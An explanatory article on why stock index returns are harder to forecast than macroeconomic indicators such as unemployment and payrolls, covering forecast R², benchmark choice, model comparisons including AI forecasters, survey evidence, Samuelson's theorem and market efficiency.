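# Why stock index returns are harder to forecast than macroeconomic indicators

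## What is being forecast, and how is accuracy measured?

Economic forecasters predict statistics such as inflation, unemployment and output, while stock market forecasters predict share prices. The two fields share data, statistical methods and often staff, but their accuracy differs widely. Economists can usually predict next month's US unemployment rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point, but they cannot reliably predict whether a broad stock index will rise or fall over that month. This seems odd at first, because the index is the combined price of companies that operate in that same economy.

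Forecasters came close to the US unemployment rate for November 2026 but not to the change in jobs. Late that month, Morningstar's *Unemployment Rate Seen Holding at 4.1%* (2026) reported the median forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists: 4.1% unemployment in November and 80,000 new jobs. A week later the government reported a rate of 4.0%. The 32 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) were only slightly further off, having predicted between 4.2% and 4.3%. But employers had cut 6,000 jobs, where the data firm FactSet had predicted a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

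Macroeconomic forecasts can also be badly wrong. The survey's unemployment forecast was good, but October's rate was also 4.1%, so repeating the last published figure would have been just as accurate.

### Indices, returns and the equity premium

A stock index tracks the combined price of a group of shares. The S&P 500, the usual choice in American research, covers about 500 large US companies and gives the bigger ones more weight. Its level, such as 5,000, means little by itself because it depends on an arbitrary starting value.

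Investors care about an index's return, the percentage change over a period. If the index rises from 5,000 to 5,100 in a month, the return is 2%. If the companies also pay dividends worth 10 index points, the return including dividends is 2.2%. The equity premium is that return minus the return on short-term government bills, which carry almost no risk. If bills pay 0.3% that month, the premium is 1.9%. Most academic work on market forecasting concerns returns or the premium. The index's level tomorrow will almost always be close to today's, so forecasts of levels can look accurate without containing any useful information.

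### Four macroeconomic indicators

An index level is final when trading closes. Macroeconomic indicators arrive late, and statisticians keep changing most of them.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces. The US government publishes a first estimate for each quarter about a month after the quarter ends, quotes growth at an annual rate, and revises the figure repeatedly. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) puts the average size of the revisions at more than one percentage point of annualized growth. Growth first reported as 2% could easily be revised to 1% or 3%.

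Inflation is the percentage change in a price index, usually the consumer price index, over a month or a year. The government normally publishes that index around the middle of the following month. It does not usually revise the raw index, but it re-estimates the seasonal adjustment every year.

Unemployment and payroll employment appear in the same monthly report, usually on a Friday early in the next month, but they come from separate surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) defines unemployed people as those who had no job in the survey week, were available for work and had looked for it in the previous four weeks, though people on temporary layoff need not have looked. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labor force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. The rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households,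 and later revisions are small because only the seasonal adjustment changes.

Payroll employment is the number of jobs outside farming, estimated from the records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Someone with two jobs counts twice. Forecasters usually predict the monthly change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each estimate in each of the next two months as late replies come in, and once a year it realigns the whole series with nearly complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records.

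Payroll revisions can be as large as the job change first reported. The Bureau first put September 2026 at 29,000 new jobs and a month later at 60,000. A forecaster who had predicted 60,000 would have been off by 31,000 on the first estimate and exactly right on the second. In December, revisions took 78,000 jobs off September and October combined (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Payroll estimates also have sampling error. The Bureau's threshold for a statistically significant monthly change is about 122,000 jobs, so some of FactSet's 96,000-job miss in November may have been noise in the survey.

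Anyone scoring such forecasts therefore has to choose a data vintage, meaning the version of a statistic available on a given date. Carriero and colleagues compare each forecast with the figure available about six months after the month in question. The vintage of a model's inputs matters too. If a model is tested on forecasting 2009 and receives the corrected 2008 figures, it has information nobody had at the time, a fault known as look-ahead contamination. The benchmark models in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts*, an article on the Philadelphia survey, avoid this by using national accounts data only in the vintages that were public at mid-quarter.

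### The random walk and the AR(1)

Two simple models describe most of the contrast between the domains. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a constant drift and a random shock:

yₜ = d + yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here d is the drift and εₜ is a shock with an average of zero that nobody can predict from the past. The running total of winnings from a coin-tossing game behaves this way. The best forecast of the next total is the present total, and a streak of wins doesn't help predict the next toss.

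A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), differs by one coefficient:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The coefficient φ measures persistence, the tendency of the series to stay near its recent values. If φ is 1, the model is a random walk. If φ is between −1 and 1, the series is stationary, meaning it fluctuates around a fixed average μ, equal to c/(1 − φ), with a stable variance. If φ is 0, every value is a new draw around the average, and statisticians call the series white noise.

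Suppose an unemployment rate has a long-run average of 5%, stands at 4% now, and has a φ of 0.9 a month. The best forecast for next month closes a tenth of the gap, which gives 4.1%. Applying the same rule twelve times in a row gives 4.7% for a year ahead. In general, the forecast h months ahead is

μ + φʰ(yₜ − μ)

As h grows, φʰ shrinks toward zero and the forecast slides back to the average. By then the current value no longer helps.

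The forecast R² puts a number on this. It is the variance of the best possible forecast divided by the variance of the outcome, a measure that Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring predictability*, trace to the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold. Call the variance of the series σ². The only part of the forecast that varies is φʰ(yₜ − μ), and its variance is φ²ʰσ². Dividing by σ² leaves

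R² = φ²ʰ

One step ahead, this is simply φ². The table shows the result for four levels of persistence, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Monthly persistence φ | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 96% | 89% | 78% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When φ is 0.9, a forecaster can account for 81% of the variation one month ahead, 28% six months ahead and 8% a year ahead, but when φ is zero, none at any horizon. If an index level followed an exact random walk, its monthly changes would have a φ of zero.

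The decline in predictability with horizon is also easy to find in real series, though they are messier than an AR(1). Diebold and Kilian estimated that the predictability of US private investment was close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% a year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. Among its components, changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable after a year, while the predictability of spending on structures stayed above 20% even after five years.

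The formula does not work for the level of a random walk, because the variance of that level grows without limit. Diebold and Kilian instead compare a short-range forecast with a long-range one. Their measure is one minus the ratio of the expected loss (here, the squared error) at j steps to the expected loss at k steps. For a random walk it equals 1 − j/k, so a one-month forecast scores 97.5% against a 40-month forecast, even though monthly changes in the series cannot be predicted from their own past.

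### Four measures of accuracy

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (outcome − forecast)², usually averaged over many forecasts | Forecast 4.1%, outcome 4.0%: 0.01 |
| Out-of-sample R² | 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the benchmark's), on data outside the fitting sample | 19.8 against 20.0: 1% |
| Relative RMSFE | The model's root mean squared forecast error ÷ the benchmark's | 1.5 points against 2.0: 0.75 |
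| Brier score | (probability − outcome)², with the outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, usually averaged | 70% chance of a rise, and the index rises: 0.09 |

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. It also leaves awkward units, such as squared jobs, so researchers often take the square root of the average. Even then, an error in jobs can't be compared directly with an error in percentage points. The two middle measures allow the comparison by dividing a forecast's errors by those of a benchmark.

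Relative RMSFE and out-of-sample R² carry the same information, because out-of-sample R² equals one minus the square of relative RMSFE. Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST, a small neural network for macroeconomic forecasting, on US data from 1999 to 2024. Its one-month-ahead payroll forecasts had a relative RMSFE of 0.747 against an AR(1), which is a 25% smaller error or an out-of-sample R² of 44%. The typical improvement was much smaller, with a median relative RMSFE of 0.971 across all 123 series at one month, or about 6% less squared error.

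Unlike the theoretical R² in the previous section, out-of-sample R² can be negative. A Bayesian vector autoregression is a standard model that forecasts many series jointly. In the same test, its one-month-ahead forecasts of the federal funds rate had a relative RMSFE of 1.557, which corresponds to an R² of about −142%. The AR(1), with a single lag and a constant, was far more accurate.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, such as the chance that an index will rise. It runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

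### Why every figure needs a named benchmark

For the same AR(1) with φ = 0.9, the R² of the best possible one-month-ahead forecast depends on the benchmark. The forecast's squared error is 19% of the variance of the series, so its R² against the long-run average is 81%. A no-change forecast, which predicts that next month will equal this month, has a squared error of 2(1 − φ), or 20%, of the variance. Against this benchmark the R² is only 5%, and against an AR(1) with the correct coefficient it is zero.

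The Wall Street Journal survey's median forecast for the November payroll report was 80,000, which missed by 86,000. A no-change forecast, repeating October's first estimate of 165,000, would have missed by 171,000, so the economists' error was about half as large. But the average monthly gain in the year before October was 48,000, and a forecast of 48,000 would have missed by only 54,000. The economists' error was about 60% larger than that. One month is too little to judge anyone's forecasting ability, but it shows how much the assessment of a forecast can depend on the benchmark chosen.

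Brier scores have the same problem. If an index rises in 60% of months, a forecaster who says "60%" every month will average 0.24, which beats the 0.25 from always saying "50%" but requires no insight into any particular month.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* compares the survey's accuracy with that of several benchmarks, including a no-change forecast and three kinds of autoregression. In research on stock returns, the usual benchmark is the historical average, which predicts that the next return will equal the mean of all past returns. This benchmark is hard to beat because returns have little persistence, but it would be easy to beat when forecasting unemployment, which can stay away from its long-run average for years.

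### Hard series and weak forecasters

A large forecast error can mean that the forecaster is bad or that the series is hard to predict. Diebold and Kilian illustrate this with white noise with an average of zero. The best forecast is always zero, so a chart would show a flat line of forecasts beside a jagged line of outcomes. The forecasts would look poor even though no one could improve on them.

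The R² a forecaster achieves depends on both their skill and how predictable the series is. A forecaster with an R² of 60% on the series with φ at 0.9 has missed about a quarter of the attainable 81%, while an R² of zero is the best anyone can do on white noise. Forecasts of white noise that stray from its mean only add error. If they vary as much as the outcomes but are unrelated to them, the squared error doubles and the R² falls to −100%.

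A series can vary widely and still be predictable. Monthly temperatures in Chicago differ greatly over a year, and most of the variation is easy to forecast. A stock index is hard to forecast because so little of its movement follows from what people know beforehand.

In practice, nobody observes the true limit on how accurately a series can be forecast. Diebold and Kilian note that asking whether exchange rates are predictable means asking whether a particular set of information helps predict them. A series that looks like white noise given its own past may still be forecastable from other data, and a long record of failure could mean only that forecasters have used the wrong data. Comparing the same people or models across series removes some of this ambiguity. If they do well on unemployment and poorly on the stock index, a general lack of skill cannot explain the difference.

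## How much harder are index returns when the same forecasters try both?

Several forecasting models clearly beat a simple benchmark on US employment but fail to beat it on the S&P 500, using the same data over the same 25 years. Economists and AI systems that have tried both also do worse on index returns, though the evidence on how much worse is weaker.

### Five models and 123 monthly series

In the broadest test, Carriero and colleagues, who developed MACROCAST, had five models forecast 123 monthly US series at about 300 dates between August 1999 and December 2024. At each date, the models received only the data vintage then public. The scores exclude the first half of 2020 because the pandemic's extreme swings would have distorted the comparison.

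Two of the models, the Bayesian vector autoregression from the previous section and the dynamic factor model, are standard in econometrics. The dynamic factor model condenses the whole dataset into a few common factors and adds them to an autoregression for each series. Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small are general-purpose neural networks trained on large collections of time series.

MACROCAST is much smaller. Its developers trained it on about ten million artificial series, then trained it further at every forecast date on data simulated from econometric models fitted to the data available on that date. It therefore can't have been trained on the outcomes it had to predict. Chronos-2 and Moirai2-Small might have been, because their training data could include later values of the same series.

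One month ahead, MACROCAST had the lowest error on payrolls, with a relative RMSFE of 0.747. Chronos-2 was best on unemployment at 0.811, which is an out-of-sample R² of 34% against the AR(1). Contamination is unlikely to explain that result, since the Bayesian vector autoregression reached 0.814 using only data available at the time. On industrial production, the best model reached only 0.962. MACROCAST beat the AR(1) on 86% of all series at this horizon, but usually by a small margin, so its median relative RMSFE was 0.971.

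The averages also include long periods without any gain. MACROCAST's lead on payrolls and unemployment was clearest around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 financial crisis. In calm expansions, such as 2016 to 2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat.

No model beat the AR(1) on stock market variables by a statistically significant margin. The table shows the relative RMSFE of all five models three months ahead, where a value below 1 means a smaller error than the AR(1)'s.

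| Model | Payrolls | Unemployment | Industrial production | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.925 | 0.969 | 1.028 | 1.060 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.913 | 0.974 | 1.016 | 1.025 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 1.009 | 1.008 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.938 | 1.029 | 1.037 | 1.016 |
| MACROCAST | 0.851 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 1.000 |

The forecasts in the S&P 500 column have out-of-sample R² values from −12% to zero. MACROCAST did slightly better at longer horizons, reaching an error ratio of 0.994 at twelve months, or an R² of about 1%. Carriero and colleagues call differences of this size economically negligible.

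The Bayesian vector autoregression did worst on the index at three, six, nine and twelve months, although it used six months of data on every other series. Even the AR(1), which used only the index's own last return, was more accurate. Employment, output and interest rates surely matter to companies, but any signal in the other series was probably smaller than the error from estimating so many coefficients. Chronos-2 did no better than the AR(1) either, even though it may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

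The only "stock market variable" in this test is the S&P 500. The database has five series in that group, but Carriero and colleagues dropped the other four. The price-earnings ratio and the dividend yield come out too late, and the VIX (an index of expected volatility) and a consumer sentiment index had gaps or other data problems. The result is therefore solid for one American index over a quarter of a century, but it isn't direct evidence about other countries' markets.

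### What the AR(1) benchmark hides

In the table, the models did almost as badly on industrial production as on the S&P 500, with four of the five losing to the AR(1) on both. A ratio near 1 can mean either that the AR(1) has already picked up what is forecastable or that there was nothing to pick up. Carriero and colleagues give the first explanation for industrial production, because its own recent values capture its short-run movements well.

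Two series can have similar relative RMSFEs even when one is much easier to forecast than the other. Suppose an AR(1) explains 81% of the variation in a persistent series and none of the variation in another. A second model has an RMSFE, relative to the AR(1), of 0.97 on the persistent series and 1.00 on the other. Measured against each series' long-run average, that model has an R² of 82% on the persistent series and zero on the other.

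The way the researchers prepared the data hides more of the gap. To make the series stationary, they converted most of them into changes before running any model. Unemployment became the monthly change in the rate, payrolls and the S&P 500 became percentage changes, and consumer prices became the change in the inflation rate. For unemployment, this means every model starts from last month's rate, so knowing that rate doesn't improve a model's score relative to the AR(1).

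The index level is also converted to changes, which loses nothing of value because investors earn only the change. Since returns have almost no persistence, the AR(1) forecast of a return is close to the historical average. The S&P 500 ratios are therefore close to a comparison with a forecast that has no skill.

A weak benchmark can also make a model look better than it is. Housing starts and building permits entered the test as log levels, and Chronos-2's median ratio on them improved from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve. This is probably because the AR(1) gets steadily worse at tracking home building's return to normal over several months, as Carriero and colleagues suggest, and not because housing becomes easier to forecast further ahead. The ratios therefore can't rank series by how forecastable they are, but they do show that five quite different models found extra signal in employment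 and no reliable extra signal in the index.

### The Livingston Survey

Twice a year, the *Livingston Survey* collects forecasts of both the S&P 500 and many economic statistics from the same economists, who come from industry, government, banking and universities. The columnist Joseph Livingston started the survey in 1946, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990.

The two domains look alike if forecasts are judged only by bias, which means being too high or too low on average. Brown and Maital (1981), in *What do Economists Know?*, checked the survey's six- and twelve-month forecasts of more than a dozen variables and found little bias, although the economists left a lot of available information unused. Dokko and Edelstein (1988), in *How well do economists forecast stock market prices?*, studied the stock forecasts separately, and in the version published a year later they reported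 no bias for 1955 to 1985.

But an unbiased forecast can still be useless. Someone who predicts the historical average return every time will also be about right on average, without knowing anything about the year ahead. A better test is whether the economists' forecasts were closer to the outcomes than that average was.

Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research, describes a 2007 paper in which Paul Söderlind tested the survey's median stock forecasts from 1952 to 2005. Söderlind found that the historical average predicted the gain between six and twelve months after each survey more accurately than the economists did. The economists evidently expected prices to swing back toward normal over the medium term rather than follow a random walk, and the gains they predicted tended to peak during recessions.

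Forecasts like these can be less accurate than an average simply because they vary too much. Boons, Ottonello and Valkanov (2024) found that professional forecasts of stock returns had a standard deviation of about 6% a year between 1952 and 2020, compared with less than 2% for an objective forecast. The professional forecasts varied about as much as those from a regression on the price-dividend ratio fitted to the whole period with hindsight.

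Suppose annual returns have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so that always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 256. Forecasts that vary by 6 points around that average and are unrelated to what happens add 36 to the error, making it 14% larger. If they vary by only 2 points, they add 4, or less than 2%. An economist whose forecasts vary therefore needs to be right fairly often just to match the accuracy of someone who always predicts the average.

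The investment research site CXO Advisory describes a study of 120 Livingston surveys in which academics forecast the index more accurately than other groups of economists, while bankers mostly did worse. The study included a naive forecast based on the preceding return, which is much easier to beat than the historical average because returns have so little persistence.

People could also avoid some of their forecasting errors. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that was trained on data from 1970 to 2005 and then forecast earnings and stock returns through 2023, using only what investors could have known at the time. The model could depart from investors' survey answers only where doing so demonstrably improved accuracy. It avoided mistakes that the investors kept making, so surveys make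 returns look somewhat harder to forecast than they are.

None of these studies measures the economists' errors on inflation or output on the same scale as their errors on stocks. The Livingston evidence is enough to conclude that the economists' stock forecasts added nothing to a simple average of past returns, but it does not show how many times harder stocks were for them to forecast than inflation or output.

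The comparison isn't entirely fair to their macroeconomic forecasts either, because economists can look up the current level of the S&P 500 but often have to estimate the current state of the economy. After the US government shutdown in 2025, the Philadelphia Fed had to ask its panel to estimate figures for the third quarter and for October that would normally have been published by then, and many of the economists didn't answer.

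### Year-end index targets

Many Wall Street firms publish a target for where the S&P 500 will stand at the end of the coming year. *Business Week* used to collect similar forecasts from market experts each December. According to LeCompte, the experts' forecasts for 1997 to 2008 missed the index by 18.4% on average, while a mechanical extrapolation of the trend missed by 14.8%. Twelve years is a small sample, and it includes the crash of 2008, which neither method predicted.

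Targets can look better than this when they are judged on index levels. Mathematical Investor's *How accurate are market forecasters?* mentions an analysis by Nir Kaissar, who found a reasonably high correlation between the average forecast and the index's year-end price from 1999 through 2016. A high correlation between levels is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who predicted a 7% rise every December would probably achieve one too, without knowing which years would be good.

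### Share prices and economic data in ForecastBench

AI systems have also faced both kinds of question. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, releases 500 yes-or-no forecasting questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases. Most of the database questions ask whether a number, such as a share price or an interest rate, will be higher on a future date than on the day of the forecast.

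Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an agent built on Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent searches the web, looks up the history of the series, and keeps a written summary of the evidence with a probability that it updates as it works. Murphy gave it 400 past questions from October and November 2025 and combined five separate attempts at each.

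The results are in Brier Index points, calculated as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. Each row below covers 40 questions, most of which have outcomes on about three dates between a week and three months ahead. The last column converts the index back into squared error.

| Source | Subject of the questions | Brier Index | Squared error compared with always answering 50% |
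|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Finance | Share prices | 49.6 | 2% larger |
| FRED | Interest rates, exchange rates, banking data and others | 53.2 | 12% smaller |
| DBnomics | Temperatures at French weather stations | 60.8 | 39% smaller |
| Wikipedia | Chess rankings, swimming records, new vaccines | 83.0 | 88% smaller |

The agent did no better than a coin toss on share prices, and neither did Cassi, a rival AI system, or a baseline that used past frequencies and no language model. Murphy had built some caution about share prices into the agent. One of its tools extrapolates recent trends, and he pulled its probabilities nine-tenths of the way back to 50% for share prices, but only halfway for FRED data.

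Relying on history would have done worse. In Murphy's historical data for the share questions, the price had ended higher 58% of the time, but only 20% and 45% of the questions in his two test batches resolved that way. A forecaster who always said 58% would have scored below 50 on both batches. These results also show that 40 questions can prove little, since shares tend to rise and fall together and all the questions started from just two dates.

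The share questions are mostly about single companies, such as Campbell's, whose shares fell from about $30 to about $20 after the forecast date. News about one company can move its price sharply without moving the index much. So the 49.6 is evidence about share prices in general, but only indirect evidence about index returns.

The FRED score of 53.2 is surprisingly poor if economic data are so much easier to forecast than stocks. FRED is the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database of economic statistics, and the monthly series in the MACROCAST test come from the same bank.

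The main reason is the choice of series. Murphy's 40 FRED questions covered 36 series, and he judged 18 of them, including exchange rates and bond yields, to be effectively random walks. Only about eight had strong trends, and the rest fell in between. The set even included a stock index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, as economic data.

Asking only about direction also lowers the score, because such questions leave out most of what makes a persistent series easy to forecast. In the unemployment example from the previous section, the rate is 4% and the forecast for next month is 4.1%. If the monthly shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, most forecasts will land within 0.2 points of the outcome, and the AR(1) accounts for 81% of the variation in the series. Yet the chance that the rate will be higher next month than now is only 69%, and a forecaster who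 gives that probability can expect a Brier Index of about 54. If unemployment starts at its long-run average, the chance is 50% and the expected index is 50.

A different mix of FRED series would therefore give a different score. Difficulty depends less on whether a series is labeled "economic data" than on whether it is a price that traders can change at any moment or a quantity that moves slowly. The dollar's exchange rate with the pound is in the same database as bank deposits but behaves much more like a share price. MACROCAST's results also fit this pattern. Its median ratio one month ahead was 0.983 for interest and exchange rates and 0.958 for the labor market.

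Some financial series are partly predictable. Investors trade six-month Treasury bills all day, but the yield on those bills fell fairly steadily from about 5.25% to 3.5% between 2024 and 2026 as the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate, and Murphy counts that decline as partly predictable. The policy rate itself, the federal funds rate, was among the easier financial series for MACROCAST, with a ratio of 0.863. A committee sets the target for that rate and tends to move it in the same direction several times in a row, whereas no committee sets a target for the S&P 500.

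## Why do informed markets produce returns that are hard to predict?

Investors buy and sell stocks based on economic forecasts. By the time a forecast is widely known, the index has usually moved in response, so its next move depends mostly on news that few people expected. An accurate forecast of the economy can therefore be of no use in predicting next month's return.

### Samuelson's proof

The economist Paul Samuelson turned this idea into a theorem in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The simplest case is a futures contract, which fixes a price now for delivery on a later date. The buyer pays almost nothing up front, so we can ignore interest. The argument for a wheat contract has four steps.

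1. Let X be the price of wheat on the delivery date. Investors set today's futures price at their best estimate of X, given everything they know today: Pₜ = Eₜ[X].
2. Tomorrow they will know more, and they will set a new price in the same way: Pₜ₊₁ = Eₜ₊₁[X].
3. Today's best forecast of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate: Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[X]] = Eₜ[X]. This is the law of iterated expectations.
4. The expected price change is therefore zero: Eₜ[Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ] = 0.

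Anyone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow already has a reason to raise it today. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a basketball fan who keeps updating the probability that a team will win. If the fan uses the available information properly, the average of the possible next estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the current estimate.

Suppose wheat will be worth $8 a bushel after a dry summer and $6 after a wet one, and the chance of a dry summer is 75%. The futures price is $7.50. Once the weather is known, the price will rise by 50 cents with 75% probability or fall by $1.50 with 25% probability, so the average change is zero. Someone who predicts a rise will be right three times out of four but make no money on average, so predictions that are usually right about direction are not necessarily profitable.

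Mathematicians call a series like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value. "Randomly" in Samuelson's title means only that investors cannot forecast the changes from what they know. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) makes clear that it does not mean prices have no causes. Samuelson concluded that nobody could expect to profit by extrapolating past futures prices, whether "by chart or any esoteric devices of magic or mathematics" (quoted in *Analysis of short term price trends in daily stock-market index data*, 2012).

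A share differs from a futures contract because it ties up money, and investors want a return for waiting and for taking risk. LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, adds this by assuming that they require the same return r in every period. Today's price is then the expected value of the next dividend plus the next price, discounted once:

Pₜ = Eₜ[Dₜ₊₁ + Pₜ₊₁] / (1 + r)

Whatever investors know today, the expected return is r. If Pₜ₊₁ is replaced with the same formula one period later, and this is repeated indefinitely, the price becomes the discounted value of all expected future dividends. Samuelson (1973), in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly*, extended his theorem to stocks in this form. Over short periods, the required return is small compared with the index's movements. At 6% a year, it is about 0.5% a month and 0.02% a trading day, while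 the index often moves by 1% in a day.

The proof assumes that investors know how likely the various outcomes are and calculate the expected values correctly. It also requires their required return to stay constant, which LeRoy ensures by assuming that they do not mind risk. Extending the proof from one period to all future dividends requires assuming that there is no bubble, in which people pay more than the dividends justify because they expect the gap to widen. Later economists relaxed the assumption about risk. *Efficient Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2007) describes a version in which price changes are unpredictable only after each outcome is weighted by how much investors would value an extra dollar in it.

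Samuelson therefore showed what happens if investors anticipate prices properly. Whether they do is a question for data.

### A forecastable economy with unforecastable returns

The theorem holds even when the economy is predictable. Suppose dividend growth for the companies in an index follows an AR(1) with a monthly φ of 0.9, like the persistent series in the first section. Suppose also that investors know this and that their required return never changes.

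Now a shock makes this month's dividend growth 0.1 percentage points higher than expected. Investors can work out the consequences immediately. Growth will probably be 0.09 points above its earlier path next month, 0.081 the month after, and so on, so the shock eventually raises the level of dividends by about 1%. They discount the later gains slightly. In an approximation that the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller introduced in 1988, each month's growth counts for κ times as much as the previous month's, and κ is about 0.996 when the index pays a dividend of 0.4% a month. The unexpected part of the return is then

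ε(1 + κφ + κ²φ² + …) = ε / (1 − κφ) = ε / (1 − 0.8964) ≈ 9.7ε

A shock of 0.1 points therefore gives investors an immediate unexpected return of 0.97%. The table shows the average path afterward, assuming growth and the price started at normal levels.

| Months after the shock | Dividend growth above average (points) | Price relative to dividends, above normal | Return above the required return (points) |
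|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.87% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.78% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.70% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.053 | 0.46% | 0 |
| 12 | 0.028 | 0.25% | 0 |

If investors can foresee months of unusually fast dividend growth, anyone who buys in the first month pays a high price relative to current dividends. As growth returns to normal, the price-dividend ratio falls back, which cancels the benefit of the extra growth. In this example, a forecaster using the same information for both predictions would have an R² of 81% for next month's dividend growth and zero for next month's return.

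Higher persistence sharpens the contrast. If φ were 0.5, the return would be about twice the shock, but at 0.98 it would be about 42 times the shock. The growth rate would then be easier to forecast, and the index would move much more in response to each surprise. Actual dividends don't follow this pattern as neatly, since companies deliberately smooth them, but the argument works for any forecastable source of profits.

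Forecasting returns in this economy would require forecasting the shock, which means knowing something other investors don't. But if the required return varies, returns can be partly forecastable even when the price contains all available information. In *Predictability Puzzles*, Eraker analyzes a market in which a risk variable follows an AR(1). Suppose a scare lowers the index by 5% and fades with a φ of 0.9 a month. Investors can then expect an extra 0.5 points of return over the next month and 3.6 over the next year, because people who buy during the scare want to be paid for the risk. Eraker found that common measures of stock market volatility did not fit this pattern. Prices fell when volatility rose, but they did not reliably recover as it faded.

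### Announcements and the consensus

If investors have already used economists' forecast of an official statistic, its release should move the index only when the statistic differs from that forecast. Researchers test this with event studies, which measure price changes in a short window around a piece of news.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy*, follow the standard design. They measure the surprise in each release as the published figure minus the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, divided by the usual size of such surprises. They compare this with the change in S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it, because little other important news is likely to arrive in those 35 minutes. Their regression has no constant term, so it predicts a return of zero when a figure matches the consensus, however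 good or bad the figure is.

Prices react quickly to economic news. Andersen, Bollerslev, Diebold and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Price Discovery in Global Stock, Bond and Foreign Exchange Markets*, found that prices jumped when US economic news came out, and that the stock market's response to the same kind of surprise depended on the stage of the business cycle. Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan (2005), in *The Stock Market's Reaction to Unemployment News*, found that news of rising unemployment usually raised stock prices during expansions, when it tended to lower expected interest rates, and lowered stock prices during contractions.

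This makes returns much harder to forecast. To profit from the unexpected job losses in the November 2026 payroll report, a trader needed to know both that the consensus was too high and whether investors would treat the shortfall as bad news about profits or good news about interest rates.

Zhao and colleagues used the same design to test four language models from 2025. The models searched the web and estimated sixteen US indicators before the figures were released. The researchers converted each estimate into an implied surprise and then into an implied move in the index. Over six months, GPT-5, the best of the four, tied with the Bloomberg consensus, which by construction implies no move. GPT-5 estimated the indicators about as well as professional economists do, but this gave it no advantage in predicting how stocks would respond. Six months is a short test, but this is the result one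 would expect if stock prices already reflect the professionals' forecasts.

Prices also move ahead of company news. Lo cites a 1968 study by Ray Ball and Philip Brown in which prices had anticipated up to 80% of the information in earnings surprises. Prices did not always reflect the rest immediately. Ball and Brown found that they kept drifting in the direction of the surprise after the announcement, and later research confirmed this. Lo adds that even small trading costs can often wipe out the profit from such patterns.

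### Three forms of efficiency and the joint-hypothesis problem

Market efficiency is the hypothesis that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn more than the reward for risk. Eugene Fama gave the idea its usual form in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which reviewed the evidence and distinguished three sets of information.

- Under weak-form efficiency, investors cannot forecast returns from past returns.
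- Under semistrong efficiency, they cannot forecast returns from anything public, including economic statistics and company accounts.
- Under strong-form efficiency, even private information does not help.

Each form includes the ones above it. Strong-form efficiency is the least plausible. Cochrane and Moskowitz note in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* that Fama already had evidence against it in 1970, because prices rise when inside information comes out. Weak-form efficiency isn't exactly true either. Lo and Craig MacKinlay found that weekly returns on US indices from 1962 to 1985 tended to be followed by returns in the same direction.

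The semistrong form of the efficient market hypothesis matters most for economic forecasters. It could explain why public economic data did not help the Bayesian vector autoregression forecast the S&P 500, but poor estimation of the model could also explain this.

Successful forecasts are hard to interpret too. Fama pointed out that economists can't test whether a market is efficient without also assuming what return investors should have expected, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose a contract costs $30 and pays $100 if there is a recession next year. Ignoring interest, investors might pay $30 because they think the chance of a recession is 30% and are indifferent to risk. Or they might think the chance is 20%, which makes the expected payout $20, but pay half as much again because they value money more in a recession. If recessions then occur 20% of the time, buyers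 lose money predictably, and an economist cannot tell from the price whether they misjudged the odds or knowingly bought insurance.

Lo describes a study by Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler, who found that US stocks with poor returns over three years tended to do better than previous winners over the next three. Investors seemed to have overreacted, but K.C. Chan then adjusted the returns for risk and found them consistent with market efficiency.

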